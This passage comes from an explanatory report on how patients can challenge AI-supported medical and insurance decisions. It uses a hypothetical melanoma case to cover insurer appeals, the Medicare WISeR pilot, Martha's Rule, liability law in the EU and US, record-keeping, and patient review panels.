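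The plans reversed about four in five of the refusals that people appealed, but this doesn't show that four in five of all refusals were wrong. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who don't, and some win because their doctor sends a document that was missing from the first request. The plans reversed about 9% of all refusals. Nobody knows how many of the unchallenged refusals would have been reversed, so the share reversed if every refusal had been appealed could be anywhere from 9% to 98%. The figures also include decisions made both with and without AI.

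The best-known lawsuit over AI and coverage relies on the same kind of evidence. In November 2023, families sued UnitedHealth, America's largest health insurer, over its use of nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving hospital. They alleged that UnitedHealth used these estimates to stop paying too early, against doctors' advice. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions.

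The families allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, based on the share of refusals reversed on appeal. They also allege that only about 0.2% of members appeal. If both figures are right, 200 of every 100,000 people refused payment appealed and 180 of them won. Those appeals are weak evidence about the other 99,800 refusals. The families also allege that some patients who won an appeal soon received another refusal. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the families' claims but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue.

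Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required advance approval for treatment. Since January 2026, it has been testing wider use of advance approval in six states under a pilot called WISeR. Private companies use AI to help review requests for 13 types of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain. Officials say this can reduce fraud and contain costs, but doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous", as Tahir reported in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026).

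Hanson (2026) explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that each company earns a share of the savings when a request doesn't end in a payment. The two main safeguards are that a clinician must review every refusal and that a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. The second safeguard depends on patients appealing. If they appealed as rarely as Medicare Advantage members do, a company would lose its payment for 115 of every 1,000 refusals that an appeal would reverse. Medicare can also cut the companies' pay for poor quality, but only by 5–10%, according to EFF (2026), a digital rights group that sued for the pilot's records.

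Medicare's usual rules on advance approval don't allow a formal appeal of a refused request. The doctor can resubmit the request with more evidence, or treat the patient, bill Medicare and appeal if Medicare won't pay. A patient in pain therefore has to wait or find a doctor willing to risk not being paid.

In the first months, some patients had no decision to dispute. In February 2026 Medicare told Zyter, the company reviewing requests in Arizona, that it had learned Zyter hadn't sent any decision letters to patients or providers. The company reviewing requests in New Jersey had 459 cases awaiting a letter, some of them 23 days old, although it had agreed to decide within three days. EFF found a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. It also found that two companies had refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and that Virtix, which covers Washington State, had refused more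 requests than it approved.

The companies that replied to Medicare mostly blamed a rushed start, and Zyter said it was meeting its deadlines by the end of February. Hanson points out that the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. But in an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to complete in about two weeks. Congress could still stop the pilot in its next spending bill, since the current temporary funding law expires on 11 December 2026.

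### Martha's Rule

Under Martha's Rule, hospital patients in England, their relatives and staff can phone for an urgent review by a different team if they think a patient is getting worse and nobody is responding. The NHS introduced the rule in response to the death of 13-year-old Martha Mills from sepsis in 2021, after her parents' concerns went unheeded. It shows that hospitals can arrange something very similar to a second opinion at short notice, with people rather than AI, although Ploug and Holm wrote in 2023 that patients could get second opinions only for care that wasn't urgent.

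People made more than 19,000 calls under Martha's Rule between September 2024 and July 2026, including a record 1,678 in July 2026, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026). NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) gives outcomes for the first 13,481 calls. Of these, 4,336 concerned a patient whose condition was rapidly worsening. After 574 of those 4,336 calls, the patient moved to intensive care, a specialist or another higher level of care, and after 1,930 the hospital changed the treatment in some other way. At least 2,504 of the 13,481 calls (about 19%) therefore led to a change in care.

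The rule isn't specific to AI, but many of the calls resemble Joan's complaint. Hospitals calculate an early warning score from measurements such as heart rate and temperature. In 1,816 of the calls about worsening patients, the last score before the call wouldn't have triggered a review, yet 69% of those calls led to a transfer or a change in treatment. A relative or nurse had noticed something the score missed. The benefit could be smaller than it looks, because some of these patients might have got the same care without a call, and a review team may feel pressure to do something for a worried family.

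Few people call for an urgent review. English hospitals have about 1.5 million admissions a month, so the July record is roughly one call for every 900 admissions. Most patients don't need an urgent review, but some who do may not know they can ask for one. When Healthwatch Swindon surveyed 115 people for *Martha's Rule* between April and June 2026, 43% had heard of the scheme and 65% said they would feel comfortable using it.

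Relatives and carers made 72% of the calls up to March 2026, and patients made 14%. Someone with sepsis may be too ill or confused to phone. Patients without visitors are therefore less likely to benefit. Patients aged 18 or under made none of the 323 calls about children and teenagers who were getting worse.

People from the most deprived fifth of areas used this right more than their share of hospital care would suggest, accounting for 25.8% of calls about worsening patients and 21.3% of hospital care. People from the least deprived fifth accounted for 14.5% of calls and 18.2% of care. Part of the gap may reflect which hospitals joined first. Patients under 16 and those from the "other" ethnic groups accounted for a smaller share of calls than of hospital care.

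A phone call is easier than an insurance appeal, which may need medical evidence and has to meet a deadline. A chatbot can help draft the appeal, which is probably a safer use than deciding whether a lesion is harmless. But in both systems the people who object are a small and unusual group. If Joan's clinic receives few complaints about DermSort, this may only mean that most patients are unaware of the software, believe its result or have nobody to help them.

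Joan can't use Martha's Rule because it is for people in hospital. The NHS plans to extend it to all emergency departments by March 2028, after a pilot in seven hospital trusts received 69 calls and needed no extra clinical staff. An outpatient clinic could copy its most useful features by printing a phone number in every discharge letter, so that patients or their relatives can reach a clinician who can book an examination.

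## Who is liable when the AI or the clinician is wrong

A year after the clinic discharged Joan, a dermatologist examines her lesion and finds a melanoma. Legal responsibility for the decision, the last of Ploug and Holm's thirteen items, now affects whether anyone compensates her. The clinic may have told her that Dr Patel is responsible, but that doesn't determine who is liable in court. She could sue Dr Patel, the clinic or DermSort's developer, and she would need different evidence against each.

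### What Joan would have to prove

| Defendant | What Joan must prove | Useful evidence | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Patel | Careless care that harmed her | A log showing that Dr Patel never opened the photograph | A careful doctor could have missed it too |
| The clinic | Careless staff, or carelessness in choosing or supervising DermSort | Nobody passed on what she told the nurse; nobody checked what happened to cleared patients | It used DermSort as the developer instructed |
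| The developer | A defect in DermSort that harmed her | The sticker lowered her score; the software misses more cancers on skin like hers | Every test misses some cancers, and a doctor should have checked |

Joan's easiest claim may have little to do with AI. She told the nurse that the lesion had grown, which was reason enough to refer her, but nobody passed this on. A clinic is normally liable for its employees' mistakes, so she could win without calling an AI expert.

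The claim against the developer is harder, because even good software misses some cancers, so a miss doesn't prove a defect. In Health Tech World's *AI could bring healthcare liability challenges, experts warn*, the Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen says that patients have little access to information about how a system works and may struggle to suggest a reasonable alternative design, which many American states require. A version of DermSort that crops out stickers would be one such design, but it is much harder to show how a network trained on different pictures would have classified Joan's lesion.

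Joan also has to show what harm the delay caused, whichever of the three she sues, since she probably had the melanoma before anyone photographed it. Suppose 95 of 100 patients like her would survive ten years if treated at once, but only 70 would after a year's delay. Of the 30 who die after the delay, five would have died anyway, so if Joan dies in that time, the chance that the delay caused it is 25 in 30, or 83%.

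While Joan is alive, whether she can claim for a reduced chance of survival depends on the country. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), an English doctor dismissed a cancerous lump as harmless, and the delay cut the patient's chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. The UK's highest court refused to compensate him for the lost chance because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment. France and many American states do compensate patients for a lost chance. In England, Joan could still claim for any extra surgery and pain caused by the delay in her own case.

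### How mock juries judge doctors who disagree with AI

American juries often decide whether a doctor acted reasonably, and researchers have begun to test how AI affects those decisions. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 23 November 2026) reported that doctors who disagree with AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. The main study, by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025.

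Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 members of the public read about two radiologists, one who missed a brain bleed and one who missed a lung cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate.

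| What participants read about the brain bleed | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often it wrongly clears a scan | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

In the lung cancer case, 79% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Disclosing error rates helped the radiologists' defence. Bernstein thinks this is because people otherwise assume that AI is always right.

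In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the same team then had 282 people read about a radiologist who overruled a correct AI alert. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the alert, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had read it both before and after the alert. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

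Two earlier experiments concerned treatment. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) described a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor chose either the standard dose of chemotherapy or one five times as high. An AI system had recommended one of the two, and the treatment harmed her whichever dose the doctor chose. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable the decision was. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023–24 and added German participants, including physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

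| Dose given | Dose the AI recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Every group rated a dose as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, although some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Among Americans, the AI's recommendation raised the rating of either dose by 1.22 points in 2020 but only 0.42 in 2023. Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that the pattern held, but the drop suggests that following AI may protect doctors less than the first experiment implied.

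These experiments can't predict verdicts, because participants only read a short description and neither heard opposing experts nor deliberated with other jurors. The results still matter because most malpractice cases settle, and lawyers base settlements partly on what they expect a jury to do.

### The incentive to follow the machine

A doctor who fears a lawsuit has a reason to agree with AI, or to avoid asking it. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023), the researcher Dai describes a mathematical model in which doctors overuse AI when they expect it to agree with them. In the model, they use it less when they are unsure, because overruling its advice could expose them to liability. If real doctors behave this way, patients with puzzling illnesses will benefit least from AI.

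How liability affects a patient who asks a doctor to depart from AI depends on what the AI recommends. Joan wants Dr Patel to refer her despite a "low risk" rating. If he refers her and the lesion is harmless, she has little to sue over beyond a lost afternoon and perhaps a small scar. If he follows the rating and she has cancer, his agreement with the software may be a weak defence, since half the mock jurors sided with the patient even when the AI had also missed the bleed. Fear of a lawsuit should therefore make Dr Patel more willing to refer her.

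The threat of liability works against patients who want less done. If the software flags a scan, the patient may prefer to wait before having a biopsy, but a doctor who agrees to wait takes the risk that the mock jurors punished most. Bernstein worries that doctors will protect themselves by ordering unnecessary follow-up tests.

In both situations, a written reason helps the doctor as well as the patient. Joan could have asked at the time:

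> Please record that I told you the lesion has grown, that DermSort did not have this information, and why you decided for or against referring me.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. Under it, a patient doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. She has to prove that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than the law requires, and that this injured her. The directive also helps her get the evidence:

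1. Joan gives the court enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as the biopsy result and a rerun in which removing the sticker changed her rating.
2. The court orders the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results by skin colour, and can protect trade secrets.
3. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that DermSort is defective. It also does so if the software broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
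4. If proving the case is still excessively difficult because the technology is complex, Joan need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely.
5. The developer can then try to rebut the presumption.

Dr Patel's signature could deprive Joan of her rights under Article 22 of the GDPR, but it doesn't affect this claim. The developer also can't pay Joan less on the grounds that Dr Patel was careless too.

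An older ruling may also help Joan. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes a 2015 case in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled that pacemakers from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the patient's own pacemaker was faulty. The reasoning suits software, because every clinic with the same version of DermSort has the same network. Joan would still have to show that the defect caused her cancer to be missed.

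A hospital can also become liable as a manufacturer. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, this happens when someone substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. A clinic that retrained DermSort on its own photographs would risk this liability, but one that chose a threshold within the developer's permitted range probably wouldn't.

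The directive probably won't help Joan. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by the same date, according to Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted*. The clinic was using DermSort before then, so the old rules apply, and lawyers dispute whether software counts as a product under those rules. A later update could bring the software under the new rules if it changed the product substantially. Patients should also check that their country has met the deadline, because a directive doesn't by itself let one private party sue another.

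The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, such as those against a clinic. Holmberg, in *AI in Healthcare and the Liability Vacuum in EU Law*, explains that it would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a breach of duty caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025, saying it expected no agreement. Holmberg also fears that national courts will disagree about which AI systems are complex enough to trigger the Product Liability Directive's presumption of a defect. They may at first, but the Court of Justice can settle such differences. The more lasting gap is that a patient suing her clinic cannot rely on the Product Liability Directive unless the clinic counts as a manufacturer.

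### Suing in the United States

American developers often use contracts to pass liability to hospitals. Such a contract can't take away Joan's right to sue the developer, because she never signed it. But if her clinic has promised to cover the developer's losses, it will lose money by helping her prove that DermSort was defective. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, criticised these clauses in October 2026 (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

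Federal law also protects some manufacturers. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over devices that had gone through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. This protection matters less for AI because most AI devices go through the 510(k) route, and the court had allowed claims over a device cleared that way in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996).

Patients have brought few cases that test these rules. *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools for Healthcare* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) examined 12 database entries on American lawsuits, two of which seem to be duplicates, and 19 other reports of harm. None involved a claim against a physician for a decision made with AI. Most of the lawsuits were against insurers or state governments. These sources can miss cases in which a doctor using AI harmed a patient, because a patient who never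 learns about the software will sue over an ordinary missed diagnosis, and a private settlement won't appear in a database.

The case closest to Joan's, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (Alabama Supreme Court, 2023, opinion on Justia), involved software that applied fixed rules. Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic for heart screening after his father died of a congenital heart defect. Staff sent his measurements to HeartWise, whose software reported his heart ultrasound as normal. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner then gave him a clean bill of health. He died 17 days later of an arrhythmia caused by a different congenital condition. One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before his death.

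The court rejected the negligence claim against the developer, HeartWise, but revived a fraud claim because there was substantial evidence that Sampson had relied on the company's description of its programme. A patient in Joan's position therefore has reason to keep any brochure or web page that promised more than the software could do. The court also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors, on the procedural ground that the lower court had never properly considered them. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) gives only part of this outcome, reporting that the developer escaped liability because its licence left medical decisions to doctors.

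### Should clinicians carry the blame?

Doctors complain that they take the blame for systems they didn't choose and can't inspect. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Some evidence supports the complaint. Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of European radiologists in which 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% wanted to share it with the manufacturer.

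In November 2026 the AMA called for laws to protect physicians who use AI as intended. It wants developers to carry enough liability insurance, and hospitals and insurers to be liable for harm from products they require physicians to use.

One argument for keeping clinicians liable is that patients need a named person who has to answer for their care. In Ploug and colleagues' Danish survey, respondents cared more about a physician being responsible than about any other feature of the system. A doctor usually has insurance and works near the patient, whereas a developer may be a small company abroad with no assets. A doctor who can't be sued also has less reason to open the photograph and check the AI's result.

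The AMA is right that liability should follow control. If the clinic gave Dr Patel no time to look at photographs, the clinic should pay. But "as intended" is too loose a test for protecting doctors from liability, because a clinic could intend its doctors to approve forty ratings in a row. Lawmakers should protect a doctor only where someone else has taken on the liability and can pay.

In France, health professionals can be liable without fault when faulty telemedicine equipment injures a patient, according to *Liability of Health Professionals Using Sensors, Telemedicine and Artificial Intelligence* (Geny, Andres and colleagues, 2024). This gives the patient one accessible defendant, who can then recover the money from the supplier. Under a similar rule for AI, Joan would claim from the clinic, and the clinic would have to pursue the developer.

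### Shared and no-fault compensation

Some developers may voluntarily accept part of the liability. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, says that Utah is considering shared liability and that Doctronic, the company renewing prescriptions there, has bought malpractice insurance. He says health care providers remain the liable party in most states for now.

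A no-fault scheme would pay patients without anyone having to decide who was to blame. Denmark already has one for medical injuries in general. It compensates a patient if an experienced specialist would have acted differently and avoided the injury. Joan could qualify there by showing that such a specialist would have examined a growing lesion. She wouldn't have to prove that Dr Patel was negligent or that DermSort was defective.

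In *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, Sie proposes a scheme for AI injuries modelled on the American programme for vaccine injuries. A tax on vaccines funds that programme, which presumes that a vaccine caused any listed injury that appears within a set time. A missed diagnosis fits this model badly because Joan's melanoma would have harmed her to some extent anyway, so the fund would still have to estimate how much harm the delay caused. The fund would also weaken developers' incentive to fix their software unless developers with more successful claims against them paid more into it.

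All of these schemes need a record of what happened. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, an economic analysis, finds that the best liability rule depends on whether the record can distinguish the AI's errors from the patient's own actions and the natural course of the disease. It also warns that developers can design the record on which their own liability will depend. If DermSort saved only the words "low risk", Joan couldn't prove that the sticker had changed her score, and the developer would benefit from having saved so little information.

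## What hospitals and developers need in place to answer a challenge

Before the first patient complains, a clinic has to choose what to record about each AI-supported decision, because it may be unable to recover the details later. It also needs staff who can use those records to answer patients and, if necessary, make a new decision.

### What to keep for each decision

| Item | What the clinic would keep for Joan | Question it helps answer |
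|---|---|---|
| Input data | The photograph and age as DermSort received them, with any blanks or defaults | Was the age wrong, or the picture someone else's? |
| Output | The score and the probability of each diagnosis | How close was she to a referral? |
| Version | DermSort 3.2, with the clinic's own settings | Which test results apply, and can anyone repeat the rating? |
| Threshold | 3%, with the date and the name of whoever approved it | Did the clinic set it to save appointments? |
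| Who saw it | The times at which Dr Patel opened the photograph and the rating | Did a clinician look before signing? |
| What they did | Agreed, overruled or took no action, with a reason | Who made the decision? |
| Where it went | The discharge letter and the copy to her family doctor | Who needs the correction? |

A system built on a language model needs a fuller record, containing the model's whole reply and all the text it received, including the developer's standing instructions. That record may be all the clinic has left if the company that hosts the model withdraws the old version.

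The clinic should keep all this for as long as it keeps the medical record, since a missed cancer may not be discovered for a year or more. This creates more copies of sensitive data, which should have the same access controls as the medical record.

Much of the information is on the developer's computers, and the clinic has to secure it by contract. The developer should agree to supply:

- the record of each decision, in a form the clinic can export and show to the patient;
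- notice of every update, and a working copy of older versions;
- error rates at the clinic's own threshold, broken down by patient group;
- reruns with changed data within a few days of a request;
- warnings about faults that other clinics find;
- all of the records if the contract ends or the company closes.

A hospital has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) offers sample clauses and a checklist for auditing a tool before buying it.

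### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act requires much less than the table above. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, so that people can spot risks and monitor how the systems run. The act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Those logs must include the input data that led to a match and the names of the people who checked it. Joan needs almost exactly those records, but a medical device could comply without saving her photograph or Dr Patel's name.

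Clinics and developers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. This requirement doesn't apply to most medical devices until August 2028. The technical standards that would provide the details are also late. By October 2026, only the one on quality management had appeared, according to the European Parliament.

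In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance called *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. It says hospitals should ask vendors how they tested a tool and whether they will validate it on local patients, then monitor the tool and report safety problems. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) adds that hospitals should request model cards and data on bias. These steps would help a clinic discover that DermSort misses cancers on dark skin. But the guidance's sections on governance, transparency and monitoring don't call for a record of each decision or a way for patients to dispute one.

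The guidance also favours confidential reporting to outside bodies such as patient safety organisations. This lets hospitals learn from one another's mistakes, but US law generally prevents patients from obtaining what a hospital prepares for such an organisation. The clinic should therefore also put the facts of Joan's case in her medical record.

In 2026 the Joint Commission added a voluntary certificate, which Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* describes. It covers areas including a hospital's governance, data management and monitoring. It doesn't certify individual tools, so Joan would learn very little about DermSort from it.

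### A review process in order

Olenski (2026), in *AI is forcing healthcare to decide whose autonomy it will protect*, wants patients to be able to correct important context, question an output and reach someone with authority to reconsider it. A clinic could arrange this in seven steps:

1. Print one phone number and one address in every result letter. Staff should treat "my mole has grown" as a challenge, without expecting the caller to name the software or a law.
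2. Have a clinician sort challenges by urgency the same day, according to the harm a mistake could do. Anyone who might have a melanoma gets an examination within two weeks, the limit English hospitals long used for urgent cancer referrals. Nobody should wait for the logs.
3. Tell the patient in plain words what data the system used, what it concluded and what staff did with the result.
4. Give the case to a clinician who had no part in the first decision and can change it.
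5. Set a deadline for the new decision. If the reviewer misses it, the case goes automatically to a named senior doctor.
6. Correct the data, rerun the system if that would help, and send the new result to everyone who received the old one.
7. Look for other patients whom the same fault affected.

The fourth step is easy to satisfy on paper. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that an organisational chart doesn't prove oversight. Better evidence would be a named reviewer, a written statement of what that person may decide, and a record of what happened when the system went wrong. A clinic with only one dermatologist would need to arrange for a reviewer from another clinic.

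Once the review is over, the clinic might write (the names and figures are invented):

> DermSort gave your lesion a melanoma score of 1%. We refer patients whose score is 3% or higher. A sticker in the photograph had lowered your score, which is 5% without the sticker. DermSort also had no information about the lesion's growth. Dr Osei, who was not involved in the first decision, examined you on 12 March and has arranged a biopsy. We are now checking other photographs that contain stickers.

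The last sentence of the letter could matter to more people than the rest of it. Suppose 1,500 of the 6,675 people DermSort cleared had a sticker in their photograph. If the clinic crops out the stickers, reruns those photographs and finds that 60 scores rise above the threshold, it has to call back 60 people instead of 1,500. Without the stored photographs, it would have to call everyone or nobody. Missing laboratory results caused the same problem in the search for patients affected by the old kidney equations.

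A clinic should also stop using software that has a serious fault. According to the European Commission, once the AI Act's rules for deployers apply, a clinic with reason to think a system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the developer or distributor and the authorities.

### Published designs for contestable systems

Researchers have designed systems that people can contest, but have hardly tested them in care. Hirsch and colleagues introduced contestability as a design principle in *Designing Contestability* (2017). Their software scored recordings of therapy sessions to give counsellors feedback on their performance. They recommended that counsellors be able to trace a summary score back to what it was based on and record their disagreement. A follow-up paper, *It's Hard to Argue with a Computer* (2018), reported a trial with 21 counsellors and trainees. The professionals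 contested the scores, and patients had no part in it.

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink et al., 2022) draws on a literature review to identify five features of a contestable system and six practices for the people who build and run it. The features include a way to request human review and tools that let outsiders examine the system. The practices include quality checks after launch and oversight by third parties. The framework is useful here because it treats a dispute as a reason to change the system as well as the disputed decision. Alfrink's team later applied it to camera cars that gather data for a city and showed 17 civil servants a film of an imaginary version. The study tested whether officials found the idea sensible, but no member of the public challenged a real decision.

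Martha's Rule is better evidence that a review process can work in hospitals, although it wasn't designed for AI and doesn't include rerunning software or searching for other affected patients.

### Patients who examine the tools

Some hospitals ask patients to examine a system before using it on anyone. The best-documented example is at Stanford Health Care in California. HEAL-AI's *Patient Partner Panel* says the hospital's AI ethics lab trained a group of patients in the basics of AI and pays them for their time. For each proposed tool, members receive a plain-English account of what it does, how well it performs and how it might affect patients and staff. Groups of four discuss possible problems with a moderator on a video call. The ethics team then drafts a report, and the whole panel can suggest changes. The lab's page lists ten members and a meeting every couple of months, while Stanford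 Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* (2026) reports 14 members and monthly meetings.

STAT News' *How Stanford patients help expose 'fault lines' in health AI adoption* (2026) brought the panel wider attention in May. Stanford Health Policy's *STAT Features Stanford's Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care* quotes the story as crediting patients with influencing decisions on missed diagnoses and overnight blood draws. In Mello, Nag and colleagues (2026), *Engaging Patients in AI Governance*, two of the lab's leaders and two patients on the panel report that its advice was valuable and didn't slow assessments. They are describing their own project and don't compare its assessments with ones done without patients.

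This kind of collective challenge is useful because many faults are invisible in a single case and cheaper to fix before launch. A panel shown DermSort's plans could ask why the form has no box for growth. If the developer added one, every later patient would benefit, including those who would never have complained. A panel could also dispute the threshold, which would stay the same for everyone else if Joan's reviewer referred her.

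How much a panel achieves depends on who sits on it and what power it has. Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* that recruiting from patient advocacy groups favours people who are confident with both health information and technology. Stanford recruited from its existing patient partnership programme, so it runs a similar risk, though its members vary in age, ethnicity, health and technical background. *Perspective on patient and non-academic partner engagement* notes that the people most in need, such as the very ill, are often least able to take part. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues also ask whether patients can delay a purchase or only advise, as Stanford's panel does.

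*Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence* describes a patient and community board at the Mayo Clinic. Researchers, clinicians and administrators bring projects to the board for discussion, so it may miss a tool that nobody brings. Mello and colleagues point out that patients are mostly absent from AI committees elsewhere. The Joint Commission's guidance says only that a hospital's AI team "could include" people who reflect patients' needs.

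Patients can also report a faulty product to a regulator, using the FDA's MedWatch form in the US or the Yellow Card scheme in the UK. Lyell and colleagues (2023) found 266 reports involving machine-learning devices in the FDA's database up to October 2021, mostly about problems with the data the devices received. In the EU, Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach, but most of the duties that a medical device could breach don't apply yet. A report should include the product's name and version, because without them the regulator may be unable to link it to other reports about the same product.

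None of these routes will get Joan an examination. A panel doesn't see her record, and a regulator looks for patterns across many reports. Even if a panel agreed that DermSort's threshold is fair to patients as a whole, she could still have a melanoma.

### Judging whether the process works

Yu argues that the real test of a safeguard is whether it protects patients in practice. Five measures would help a clinic find out:

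| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Patients in a random survey who knew that software had rated them | A survey of people who complained would overstate it |
| Challenges | Number per 1,000 AI-supported decisions | It rises when notices improve |
| Speed | Days from first contact to an examination or new decision, including the slowest cases | An automatic reply can stop the clock |
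| Changes | Share of reviews that end in a different decision | Zero may mean that reviewers approve everything |
| Fairness | The other four measures by age, sex, skin colour, language and disability | Small groups produce very few challenges |

A low number of challenges does not prove that patients are happy, although a clinic will be tempted to present it that way because the number is the easiest figure to collect. Suppose 20% of the 6,675 people DermSort clears know about the software, 10% of those doubt the result, and a quarter of the doubters get in touch. The clinic will then receive about 33 challenges, or five per 1,000 people cleared.

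Suppose DermSort's sensitivity is 80% instead of 95%. It clears 6,750 people and misses 100 cancers instead of 25. If patients with a missed cancer are no more likely than others to object, the clinic will receive 34 challenges, just one more than before, despite four times as many missed cancers. But if better letters raised awareness from 20% to 80%, challenges would rise to about 134 with no change in the software.

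The clinic therefore needs to review some decisions that nobody challenged. Suppose reviewers change seven of the 33 challenged decisions, then examine a random sample of 500 unchallenged decisions and change ten. At that rate, about 133 of the remaining 6,642 patients would have received a different decision if they had asked for a review. Because the sample is small, the true number could be from about 70 to 240, but even the low end is ten times the seven patients whose challenges succeeded.

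Comparing groups is harder. If one patient in ten has dark skin, the clinic would expect about three of the 33 challenges to come from dark-skinned patients, but it could easily get one or six by chance. A survey of awareness can reach several hundred people in each group, so it would show much sooner whether some patients are being left out.

### Cost and staff time

Storage is cheap for a system like DermSort. At five megabytes each, 10,000 photographs take up 50 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. Keeping old versions of the software working costs more, and the developer will probably charge for it.

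Most of the cost is staff time. If each of the 134 challenges takes half an hour of a dermatologist's time at €120 an hour and an hour of other staff time at €40, the total is €13,400, or €1.34 for each of the 10,000 patients DermSort rates. The random check of 500 patients would cost €30,000, at half an hour of a dermatologist's time per patient, but the clinic wouldn't have to repeat it every year unless the software or its patients changed. Searches like the one for stickers would add to the cost at unpredictable times.

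Patient panels also need staff to write the explanations and run the meetings. Stanford's lab depends partly on research grants, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Healthcare AI*, though the lab hopes to develop a process that smaller hospitals can use.

Small hospitals and those that serve mainly poor patients have the most trouble paying for what they need to answer a challenge. CHCANYS, an association of community health centres in New York State, lists the centres' difficulties as limited IT, overstretched compliance staff and little power to negotiate with vendors. The centres' patients are also at higher risk from biased AI. Runquist proposes a tiered approach for small hospitals and those with mainly poor patients. Health centres could also buy software jointly, on one set of contract terms. They could review one another's cases, so that each has a reviewer who took no part in the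 original decision, without having to hire one.
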